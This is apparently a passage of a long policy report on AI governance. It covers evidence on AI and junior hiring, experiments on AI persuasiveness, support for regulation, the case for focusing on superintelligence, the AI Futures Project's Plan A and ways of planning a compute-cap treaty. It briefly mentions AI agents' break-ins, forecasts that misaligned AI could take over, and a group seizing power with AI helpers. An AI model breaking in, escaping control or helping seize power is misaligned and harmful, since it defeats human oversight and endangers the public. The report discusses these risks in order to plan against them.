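| Nothing else | −17.9 percentage points |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| Remote work, degrees and interest rates together | −8.0 |

Chance could explain the last figure. Adjusting for degrees may hide some of AI's real effect, since language models are especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. The evidence is also weaker because exposed and unexposed occupations had already followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and because the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

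Lambert and Schindler (2026) think remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. In *The Broken Ladder*, they argue that beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them, and both are harder when everyone works from home, so companies may prefer experienced staff. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered remote work and AI separately, each seemed to explain a similar fall in the share of new hires who were junior, about 5 percentage points between occupations with low and high exposure. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

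AI and remote work are easy to confuse as explanations for young graduates' trouble finding work, because people can do many of the most AI-exposed jobs from home. The timing fits remote work better than AI. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The article also cites a New York Fed analysis that linked rising unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI did not explain it. In Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask reports no consistent harm to new workers in AI-exposed occupations.

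Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own data on remote work for the adjustment in the table, and most of the gap remained. The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Lambert and Schindler studied the junior share of hiring in four countries up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young employees at American firms up to June 2026, when AI was more capable and more companies used it. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the two causes may also be connected, because remote work split junior jobs into separate digital tasks that AI could then take over.

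Graduates' difficulties also have older and broader causes. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* shows that recent graduates were losing ground to other workers for years before companies widely used generative AI. In September 2023, only 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has risen among young people without degrees, although they are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This counts against AI as the main cause of the weak job market for young people, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect in particular jobs, such as software development and customer service.

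So far, AI has probably not caused anything like the mass displacement in Leicht's argument, though it may have made some first jobs harder to get. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a job that a company never advertises attracts less attention than a layoff. The evidence can't show what would happen if AI replaced most office workers, because the AI it covers had not done so.

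The political effects of a layoff may depend more on whom the public blames than on whether AI caused it, as Jedlička observes. If remote work were the main reason young people struggled to find jobs, a government that restricted AI to help them would achieve little. It might also use up political support that it later needed for rules against more dangerous AI.

### How well can AI persuade people?

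One pathway Barnett lists is that AI companies may use their own systems to turn the public against restraint. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how persuasive such systems are through four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the experiments on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table gives each group's effect relative to a chat on an unrelated topic.

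| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then practised against the AI system that had beaten them, but this did not clearly improve their results. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it sent nearly 300 words at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. It could therefore make many more factual claims, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at spotting false claims.

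AI also did better at raising money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this influence faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for long, but one shortly before an election might still matter, as might repeated conversations with a chatbot someone uses every day.

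The experiments also didn't test whether AI can get people to listen, which is one of the main difficulties of persuasion. Participants had agreed to take part, whereas voters can ignore a campaign's messages. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could still shift to whoever runs the best systems. Even if every campaign had equal access, the companies that built the systems could decide which positions the systems would argue for, and a company facing regulation would have an interest in that choice. But campaigners for stricter rules could use persuasive AI too, and cheap persuasion might help small groups more than rich ones, which can already hire professionals.

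### Can disruption create support for regulation?

Leicht's critics can point out that fear and anger sometimes produce good laws. During the Great Depression, the United States created federal deposit insurance and Social Security, both of which still exist. Something similar may be happening with AI. In the November 2026 exit poll, many voters said AI had mattered to their choice, the European Union responded to the Grok scandal with a ban, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their agents' break-ins.

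These cases weaken the claim that disruption makes sound policy nearly impossible. But most of them concern a specific harm with a fairly obvious remedy, whereas people would have to accept restrictions on superintelligence before seeing the worst harm. Anger about job losses or electricity bills may lead to rules that do little about superintelligence. For example, if one American state stopped approving data centres, developers might build them in another state and train the same models. The exit poll also doesn't show which policies voters wanted.

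Public anger could also divide people instead of uniting them behind regulation. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose income depends on the AI industry and people who have lost work or independence because of it. He thinks this conflict could begin before very advanced AI exists, because people expect it to arrive. In that case, the disruption in Leicht's argument could come before human-level AI, and governments might face it even if progress later became very fast.

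A crisis can also lead to both good and bad policies. The Depression led to Social Security in the United States, but it also helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany. German democracy was young and had powerful enemies, so a country's response to a crisis may depend on its existing institutions. This supports Leicht's advice to strengthen institutions early, even if he is too pessimistic about what governments can do under pressure.

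### When progress seems to stop

Support for regulation can also fade when AI progress seems to stall. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warned that progress might plateau if investors lost patience or researchers had to look for a new approach. Politicians would then feel less urgency, companies would ask them to remove rules to revive progress, and people who had warned of disaster would lose credibility.

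Meanwhile, the danger could grow. Computing power would probably keep getting cheaper during a plateau, since many other industries also pay for better chips. If its cost halved every two years, a company with the same budget could buy four times as much after a four-year plateau. Whoever found a better method could then scale it up quickly. People and businesses would also be used to relying on AI, so they would adopt a new kind of system faster than they adopted the first chatbots. Its early faults would do more harm, and safety methods designed for the old systems might not work on it.

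The White House advisers' reaction to GPT-5 in August 2025 suggests politicians may become complacent whenever progress only looks slow. But the mood didn't last, and about a year later, after the attack on Hugging Face, the same administration signed its accord with six AI companies. A real plateau of several years might do more lasting damage, because no new incident would remind people of the danger.

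Leicht recommends that advocates admit that progress may slow, and that governments employ experts who can follow the field when public interest is low. Employing those experts could be hard, since legislators are most tempted to cut an AI agency's budget during quiet periods.

### Evidence about governments

None of the studies of jobs or persuasion measured whether governments were making worse decisions or paying less attention to citizens. To test Leicht's argument, researchers would need to compare similar governments that had experienced different amounts of disruption from AI, and judge how good their later decisions were. Judging those decisions would be difficult because people disagree about which AI policies are good.

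Governments seem to be struggling to keep up with AI. The EU's AI Office, for example, is reportedly short of staff. But governments had similar trouble with social media, and Leicht himself mentions American lawmakers who did not understand how social media companies worked. These problems suggest that governments are unprepared for AI, but not that AI has made them less capable.

The process Kulveit and colleagues describe should be easier to observe, because it begins with governments relying less on people's work. This hasn't happened on a large scale. Pay for work has stayed near 60 percent of the American economy for about a century, and taxes on individuals' income and wages still provide most federal revenue.

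## Should governance still concentrate on the end-state?

Someone could accept that near-term changes often defeat long-run policies and still think that AI governance should concentrate on superintelligence. If one outcome will decide humanity's future, it may deserve most of the effort even though plans for it are fragile. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, disagrees, arguing that nobody can choose good plans for that outcome without knowing what will change before then.

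### The case for yes

The simplest argument for concentrating on the end-state is that if superintelligent AI escaped human control, people might never regain it, and the loss would undo whatever earlier policies had achieved. In a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says he thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people.

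But high stakes don't by themselves justify ignoring everything else. Problems such as how to share AI's benefits matter only if people keep control, so their importance depends on the chance that people do. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50 percent and another at 2 percent. The first has 25 times as much reason as the second to work on preventing a takeover, but still about half as much reason to work on the other problems (0.50/0.98).

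A second argument is that advanced AI may arrive before AI's other effects have had time to matter. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Governments would then face superintelligence with roughly the institutions they have today, which would make planning easier. And if AI had not yet disrupted much else, few people would be preparing, so those who did could have unusual influence.

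Policies for a short transition also soon stop being useful. The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse give an example from science: if AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, extra money for searching by hand helps only until the AI arrives. Similarly, a programme to teach office workers to use AI becomes less useful as the software gets easier to use, and useless if the software takes over the work.

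### Three trajectories

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the best policy depends on which of AI's large effects comes first. It illustrates this with three hypothetical trajectories. One begins with an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities advance very quickly because AI systems improve their successors.

| Trajectory | What happens before superintelligence | What to do now |
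|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off the explosion | Prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to slow development together |
| Turbocharged economy | AI speeds up growth and research, makes some people very rich and puts many others out of work | Write technical and legal rules for AI agents of about human ability, and keep power balanced among people |
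| Epistemics first | People come to rely on AI to find information, make decisions and coordinate | Prepare for more ambitious cooperation, and stop AI advisers from misleading their users |

For example, advocates might plan to brief a few members of Congress as soon as a test shows that a model is dangerous, and ask them for an emergency pause. On the silent path this could work, because the same legislators would probably still be in office and the procedures would be familiar. In a turbocharged economy, the advocates might find a different party in power and voters who care mostly about lost jobs, much as Leicht fears. If AI had first changed how people reason, legislators might ask their own AI advisers whether the warning was true, and the reliability of those advisers would matter more than the briefing.

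The order also affects what can wait. Forethought thinks that on the silent path it makes sense to leave most other transformations to superintelligent AI, since they would come after it. On the other two paths, people would have to deal with some of them without its help.

People may also be able to change the order. Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous and suggests speeding up technologies that would help society cope, such as coordination tools. This could backfire if companies spent the profits from those tools on building more capable general models.

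### Will much change before AGI?

Forethought regards an exclusive focus on AGI as a bet on something close to the silent path. It gives three reasons to doubt that AGI will come that suddenly. Current AI already seems close to systems that could transform other fields. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems somewhat weaker than AGI should appear earlier and change a lot. Although businesses can be slow to adopt new technology, they sometimes adopt it very quickly once it is good enough.

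Smooth progress can still be fast, which weakens the argument about jumps. If AI improved steadily from a useful assistant to a superhuman researcher in eighteen months, there would be no jump, but few hospitals or ministries would have reorganised in that time. The important comparison is between how quickly AI improves and how quickly everyone else adopts it. AI companies may adopt it first, and Kokotajlo complains that they are automating their own jobs before other people's. American payroll records showed no general loss of jobs by June 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Both points fit the silent path fairly well.

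Politics has changed much faster than employment. In the three years after October 2023, the United States introduced mandatory reporting for the largest models, abolished it, and then negotiated a voluntary accord with six AI companies. Chip export policy changed direction several times. Most of this happened without AI first transforming the economy. Forethought's article is about transformations that AI causes, but an ordinary election can also ruin a plan. Anyone who assumes little will change before AGI therefore needs it to arrive before the relevant politicians and policies change, as well as before AI transforms the economy. That is much less likely than AGI arriving before mass unemployment.

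### Where can people make the most difference?

Forethought accepts that people working on AI safety could have an outsized influence on the silent path, because few others would be paying attention. But it thinks the other trajectories also offer extra leverage, and that in practice people are often poorly placed to help with a sudden intelligence explosion.

Its main argument is that only people alive now can prepare for the first transformation, while people alive after it can work on later ones. More people will probably be working on AI by then, and AI may do much of the research, so early work on distant problems might add little. People can also predict the near future better than the distant future.

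This shows that people should work on whatever comes first, which on the silent path is the intelligence explosion itself. The argument therefore supports working on early economic or social changes only if they will come before AGI, so it doesn't rebut someone who expects AGI first.

The claim that people are poorly placed to help with a sudden explosion would apply even on the silent path, but Forethought offers little evidence for it. It gets some support from Kokotajlo himself, who doesn't expect people to solve the main problems in time. But a small improvement in the odds of avoiding a permanent catastrophe could be worth more than a large improvement in how a country handles unemployment.

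Neglect of superintelligence would give safety researchers a lot of influence, but that neglect is also less certain than it was. AI and data centres already mattered to many American voters in November 2026. Voters who dislike data centres may have no view on superintelligence, so it could still be neglected, but it would be easier to raise than if AI had caused no controversy.

Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than a world AI has already changed, though it doesn't think focusing on that path is clearly wrong. This conclusion seems reasonable on the evidence so far, but fast-moving politics supports it more strongly than Forethought's argument about technological jumps does.

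### Which problems can wait for aligned AI?

A more radical version of the argument for concentrating on the end-state says that people should work only on alignment now. If superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it will take over and no other problem will matter. If it is aligned, it can solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), think this argument is right about some problems but wrong about many others.

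| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching by hand for new drugs | Mostly | AI will soon be able to do far more of this work |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late, though a few people should become experts |
| Settling other star systems | Partly | A temporary ban could postpone the decision until AI can help |
| A small group using AI to seize power | No | The group might need only moderately advanced AI, and would then control what came next |
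| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting precedents now that may last |
| Sharing power between the United States and China | No | Whoever gained superintelligence first would have little reason to share |

A seizure of power is the clearest exception. A group with a government's or company's resources and willing AI helpers would have an easier task than an AI acting alone, so it could seize power before AI was capable of taking over by itself. Alignment would not help if the AI were aligned with the people who had seized power.

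Other problems can't wait because preparing for them is slow. Treaties take years to negotiate. The Kigali Amendment took seven, and superintelligence might not make governments agree much faster. Political leaders and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives will often have taken office long before. Officials also need to be able to use the AI, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American and British civil servants who do sensitive work can't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Governments could start changing their procurement and security rules now.

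A deal to share power is possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. Both options give the same share on average, so this is true only if governments dislike risk. If, for illustration, a country values its share according to the share's square root, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 (√0.2) and the gamble 0.2. Once one country had won, it would no longer have this reason to share, so it might break an earlier promise to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such a promise credible is very hard, and hope AI can help.

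Someone who thinks nobody can align superintelligence would reject deferring problems to AI, since no AI would ever be fit to take them over, and would work on preventing superintelligence instead. For everyone else, the exceptions are a strong objection to working on alignment alone. Several involve events before superintelligence that could permanently determine who controls it, so even people who care only about the end-state have reason to work on them.

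### Viatopia

MacAskill has also proposed a different kind of target, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He thinks people can agree on what would put society in a good position without agreeing on an ideal society, just as people lost in the wilderness may not know where to go but know that higher ground would give them a better view.

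MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but earlier utopias often look appalling to later generations. The other approach, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this would not help people decide what to do first if superintelligence brought many huge problems at once.

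A society in viatopia might have these advantages:

- material abundance and advanced science
- the ability to trade and to avoid war
- a very low risk of catastrophe
- many possible futures still open
- good ways of debating values and making collective decisions

Aiming for intermediate conditions helps when a policy's final goal is uncertain or disputed. Governments that disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence could still agree to keep the choice open. Intermediate conditions are also easier to check than how good the distant future will be. An official can find out whether a country still has competitive elections or a working channel for reporting AI incidents.

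MacAskill criticizes piecemeal engineering for not settling whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down for safety, but viatopia doesn't yet settle this either. His list of viatopia's features includes both abundance and low risk, and he doesn't rank them. He also wants society to keep its options open while making its new institutions hard to overturn, and these aims can conflict. He calls the list provisional and plans to say more about what viatopia would look like.

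Choosing a nearer target mainly reduces how much people have to predict. Intermediate developments are still a danger, because they can always happen before society reaches viatopia.

### A plan with stages

It's hard to find anyone who aims only at the end-state. Even the MIRI draft treaty deals with chip smuggling and existing models from the start. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a still more detailed sequence called Plan A. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and its scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026).

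Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, describes the stages:

1. In the late 2020s, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. They take control of the supply of new chips, locate about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them into data centres that both countries can inspect.
2. From the early 2030s, companies train better models under a limit on capability, which both countries raise together.
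3. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AI about as able as the best human experts, keep it in secure data centres, and use it to work on alignment.
4. Around 2040, if they are very sure the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. People continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence comes afterwards.

Intermediate developments shaped much of this schedule. Alexander explains that the main reason not to go more slowly is that the deal might collapse, as the New START nuclear treaty did when Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine. Another reason is that a country could hide the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips and slowly develop dangerous AI on them, which the group expects would take more than a decade. Cheaper hardware and better methods could also allow people whom inspectors can't find to train dangerous AI.

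The estimate for hidden chips is sensitive to algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then in under four years the hidden 1.5 percent could do what all the country's chips could do at the start (3^3.8 ≈ 65). That might still not be enough for an intelligence explosion, and Alexander thinks governments could slow algorithmic progress somewhat. But Plan A also requires companies to publish their research, which a secret project could read.

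Kokotajlo wants progress under the deal to be reversible. If the deal collapsed, the world might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when it began, so a new race would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. He proposes destroying the data centres built since the signing. But the economic growth that makes the deal attractive would also make this safeguard harder to use. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and AI's output pays for a dividend to citizens. A president could probably order the destruction in 2031, but by 2037 it would threaten most people's income.

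The plan examines domestic politics less closely than it examines foreign governments. Alexander says the scenario assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries respond as they realistically would. The deal would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and Kokotajlo himself expects AI to destroy and rebuild political factions during those years. In a comment on the group's announcement, one reader said the plan also leaves out the possibility that the US government takes over the AI companies. These gaps are serious, since a change of president was enough to end Biden's order on AI.

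Later stages depend heavily on earlier ones. AI Futures Project acknowledges, in a list of research topics that follows up on its *Plan A*, that many of the topics matter only if someone has already slowed the intelligence explosion. The group puts the chance of Plan A or something similar happening at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo, who supports the plan because he considers every alternative worse, thinks it would still carry roughly a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that such a plan happens and avoids catastrophe.

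Whether to support the plan also depends on how soon one expects superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects it soon, but writes that people who don't should oppose anything like Plan A. They would be accepting inspections and limits on research to prevent something they think isn't coming. Semafor reports that critics who favour faster AI development object for a different reason, dismissing the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity.

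### An illustrative choice

The choice between plans depends on how much changes before superintelligence arrives. Suppose a plan that concentrates on the end-state succeeds with probability 0.5 if little changes, but only 0.1 if a lot does. An adaptable plan succeeds with probability 0.35 if little changes and 0.3 if a lot does. These numbers are invented, since nobody can measure them for a real policy.

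If p is the chance that little changes, the chances of success are:

End-state plan: 0.5p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.4p

Adaptable plan: 0.35p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.05p

The end-state plan is better if 0.35p is greater than 0.2, or p is above about 57 percent. If p is 30 percent, the end-state plan succeeds 22 percent of the time and the adaptable plan 31.5 percent. If p is 70 percent, the figures are 38 and 33.5 percent.

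The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | End-state plan is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 57% |
| Adaptable plan succeeds with 0.45 if little changes | 80% |
| End-state plan succeeds with 0.7 if little changes | 36% |
| End-state plan succeeds with 0.2 if a lot changes | 40% |
| Adaptable plan succeeds with only 0.15 if a lot changes | 25% |
| Success counts twice as much if little changes | 40% |

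If planners would give up little by making a policy flexible, as in the second row, they should make it flexible unless they are very confident that the world will stay much the same. If flexible policies don't cope well with change, as in the fifth row, there is much less reason to choose them. The last row represents the argument about leverage. In a world where little had changed, few other people would be working on the problem, so a successful plan might make twice as much difference.

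The speed of AI progress affects the answer by changing p. If each year brings a 20 percent chance of a change large enough to upset the end-state plan, the chance of avoiding one is 64 percent over two years (0.8^2) and 51 percent over three (0.8^3). With the original numbers, the end-state plan is then better only if superintelligence arrives within about two and a half years. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, that limit rises to about five years. People who agree on when superintelligence will arrive can therefore still prefer different plans if they expect different amounts of political and economic change before then.

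Finding out early whether much will change would also be valuable. At the break-even point, each plan succeeds about 33 percent of the time. If officials had the answer before committing to a plan, they could choose the better one each time and succeed about 41 percent of the time (0.57 × 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.3).

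## How can disruptive developments be anticipated?

Officials can adapt a policy in time only if they learn early that one of its assumptions is failing. In RAND's Assumption-Based Planning, planners start from an existing plan and identify what would make it fail. Other methods include simulating many possible futures, acting out a crisis, watching for early signs of a new capability, and collecting forecasts from experts. Forecasts are the easiest to check against events, and most forecasters have recently underestimated technical progress in AI.

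### Assumption-Based Planning

Dewar and three RAND colleagues described the method in a 1993 report for the US Army. The Army had been making long-range plans by extending current trends, which works badly when the world changes as abruptly as it did when the Soviet empire collapsed. Their alternative has five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could overturn them within the period the plan covers.
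3. Choose signposts, which are observable events or measurements showing that an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which usually help to keep an assumption true.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail anyway.

Dewar illustrates the last two steps with the example of planning to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour beforehand to lend you theirs is a hedging action. Hedging actions are usually harder to think of, because planners have to imagine that their plan has already gone wrong.

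The RAND team tried the method on a draft of the Army's future doctrine. They read the documents, interviewed the people who wrote them, and settled on 23 assumptions, eight of which the documents never stated. They then asked 16 experts to imagine waking after a thirty-year sleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job was. From these questions, the team learned which changes the experts thought possible and important, while keeping them from simply extrapolating from the news. The team matched these changes to the assumptions and chose four pairs to study in detail. One paired the assumption that the Army would help keep the world stable with the possibility that the United Nations would take over that role.

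There is little evidence that this improves plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Dewar later reported that a typical application reveals at least one or two important assumptions that the planners hadn't noticed. In 1987, RAND pointed out one such assumption, that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The Army changed its doctrine to stress the importance of that lead. The assumption has since become safer, but nobody can tell whether RAND's warning made any difference.

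### Applying it to a cap on training compute

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues suits the method because it states many of its assumptions openly. Planners can draw more from Barnett's pathways, and can find unstated ones by asking why the treaty's measures would make sense. For instance, the treaty would let inspectors see training data that may contain health records, trade secrets or classified information, and would use logging and other oversight to prevent leaks. This works only if companies and governments trust the inspectors.

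The assumption that training large models takes electricity is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable. An assumption about the price of an H100 chip is vulnerable, since the price will certainly change, but it isn't load-bearing, because the treaty limits computing power and not spending. Vulnerability also depends on the period considered. Few of the treaty's assumptions may be in danger over two years, but nearly all of them are over the decades that Scher and colleagues think it might have to last.

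The table applies the remaining steps to six assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. The draft already includes some of the shaping actions, such as restricting research and banning large modifications of old models. Most of the other entries are illustrations.

| Assumption | What could overturn it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model needs more chips than anyone can hide | Better training methods | A model trained with under 10^23 FLOP passes a test of dangerous ability | Restrict research on efficient training | Prepare a lower chip limit and train more inspectors |
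| Nobody can train a dangerous model across scattered small clusters | Methods that send less data between sites | Someone trains a mid-sized model over ordinary internet connections at little extra cost | Restrict research on distributed training | Practise detecting such runs from network traffic |
| Models that predate the treaty are safe to run | Better prompting or longer inference | An old model passes a test of dangerous ability that it used to fail | Ban large modifications | Work out how to monitor inference |
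| Few factories can make advanced chips | A new supply chain | An uninspected factory begins large-scale production | Control sales of chip-making machines | Prepare to inspect more factories |
| Inspectors can tell training from inference | Training that tolerates slow connections between chips | Inspectors fail blind trials | Limit networking in data centres meant for inference | Develop monitoring devices for the chips |
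| Washington and Beijing both support the treaty | An election, a war or a decisive lead | One government repeatedly delays inspections | Share the benefits of permitted AI | Agree on how to seal chip clusters if the treaty breaks down |

A signpost should be clear and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues found this difficult for political assumptions. For example, even if the United Nations sent troops to several conflicts, it might not have replaced the United States as the world's policeman. The last signpost in the table is ambiguous too, because a government might delay an inspection either to hide a training run or because of a visa dispute. Technical signposts are usually clearer, but a cheating country would try to mislead inspectors about them too, so inspectors should rely on their own measurements where they can.

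### A signpost that may already have appeared

The draft's assumption that existing models would not speed up the creation of superintelligence now looks weaker. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how quickly Anthropic was improving its AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models.

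If METR is right, governments that signed the treaty in 2027 would probably have to police inference as well as training.

The signpost isn't clear, though. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, which could mean anything from a modest speed-up to a dramatic one. Anthropic also redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate. And the models were helping a company with expert researchers and huge data centres, so a small group running the same models might gain much less.

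### Searching many simulated futures

Planners who examine assumptions one at a time can miss failures caused by a combination of changes. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed robust decision making as a way to find such failures. Analysts build a simple computer model, vary its uncertain inputs over wide ranges, and test a policy in thousands of the resulting futures. In each future they can measure the policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy. They then look for what the futures where the policy does badly have in common, revise the policy and run the search again. The aim is a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, so people can agree on it without agreeing on which future is likely. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes a study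 that used the method to look for a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

A very small version for the compute cap might vary only algorithmic progress and the number of clusters a secret project can link together. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations when the treaty begins. One unmonitored cluster of 16 chips can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, which is too few by a factor of about 200. With ten linked clusters, the factor is about 20. The table gives the time until better methods close the gap.

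| Yearly fall in the compute needed | One cluster | Ten linked clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 13 years | 7.4 years |
| 2-fold | 7.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 3-fold | 4.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 6-fold | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

If the treaty has to last ten years, it succeeds in only one of these eight futures. Lowering the chip limit from 16 to 8 doubles the gap, but the treaty still fails in the other seven. At a threefold yearly fall, the lower limit adds only about eight months. If research restrictions instead make each year's progress take two years, every figure in the table doubles and the treaty succeeds in three futures. With both changes, it succeeds in five.

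The lower chip limit is therefore worth having mainly if the research restrictions also work. Someone who tested the two measures separately might miss this. But success in five of the eight futures doesn't mean a 62.5 percent chance of success, because the eight aren't equally likely. The search also covers only the uncertainties that analysts put into the model, which leaves out elections and a war over Taiwan.

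### Scenarios and role-play games

A scenario is a detailed story about one possible future. A well-known success comes from the oil company Shell, as described in a book by its planner Peter Schwartz and summarised by Dewar and colleagues. In the 1980s Shell was considering a very expensive platform for a North Sea gas field. The investment relied on high gas prices, which could collapse if European countries dropped an informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up to the West, and listed politicians and economists who might lead the change. One was Mikhail Gorbachev, so his rise to power in 1985 was a useful signpost. But this is one company's account of a success, and a fair judgement of the method would also require knowing how many of Shell's scenarios never happened.

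Role-play games are useful when the outcome depends on how several parties react to each other. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. The people who ran 43 of these games reported in 2024 that players often negotiated international agreements and then had trouble keeping them in place. Such results could help the drafters of a real treaty notice weak points, but the drafters can't tell from them how likely real governments are to behave that way. The designers' rules also affect how much players gain by cheating.

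The best evidence for role-play comes from outside AI. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting the decisions made in six real conflicts. Participants using unaided judgment were right 28 percent of the time, game theorists 37 percent, and groups who acted out the conflict 64 percent. These conflicts had identifiable parties and a short list of possible decisions. Superintelligence would be much less familiar, and the players might not know which decisions were possible.

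Scenarios and games may also help by changing how participants think. In his newspaper column *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, Tim Harford values scenario planning partly because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think about the unexpected. He also cites research by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation. That would help if rival parties had to support the same treaty. But there seems to be no controlled study of whether officials make better AI policy after playing an AI game.

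### Canaries

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggest a way to identify early warning signs, or "canaries", of transformative developments in AI. Experts would be asked which milestones have to come before such a development, and their answers would be used to draw a diagram of which milestones make others possible. A milestone that leads to many others is a good canary because rapid progress in several directions could follow it. Cremer and Whittlestone sketch how this could work for harmful effects of language models and for progress towards AI about as capable as people.

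A canary is useful only if it rarely appears when the danger isn't coming. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a dangerous capability will arrive within two years. Suppose also that the canary appears first in 80 percent of cases where the capability is coming, but also appears in 20 percent of cases where it isn't. Seeing the canary should raise their estimate from 20 to 50 percent. If the canary instead appears in 60 percent of cases where the capability isn't coming, seeing it should raise the estimate only to 25 percent.

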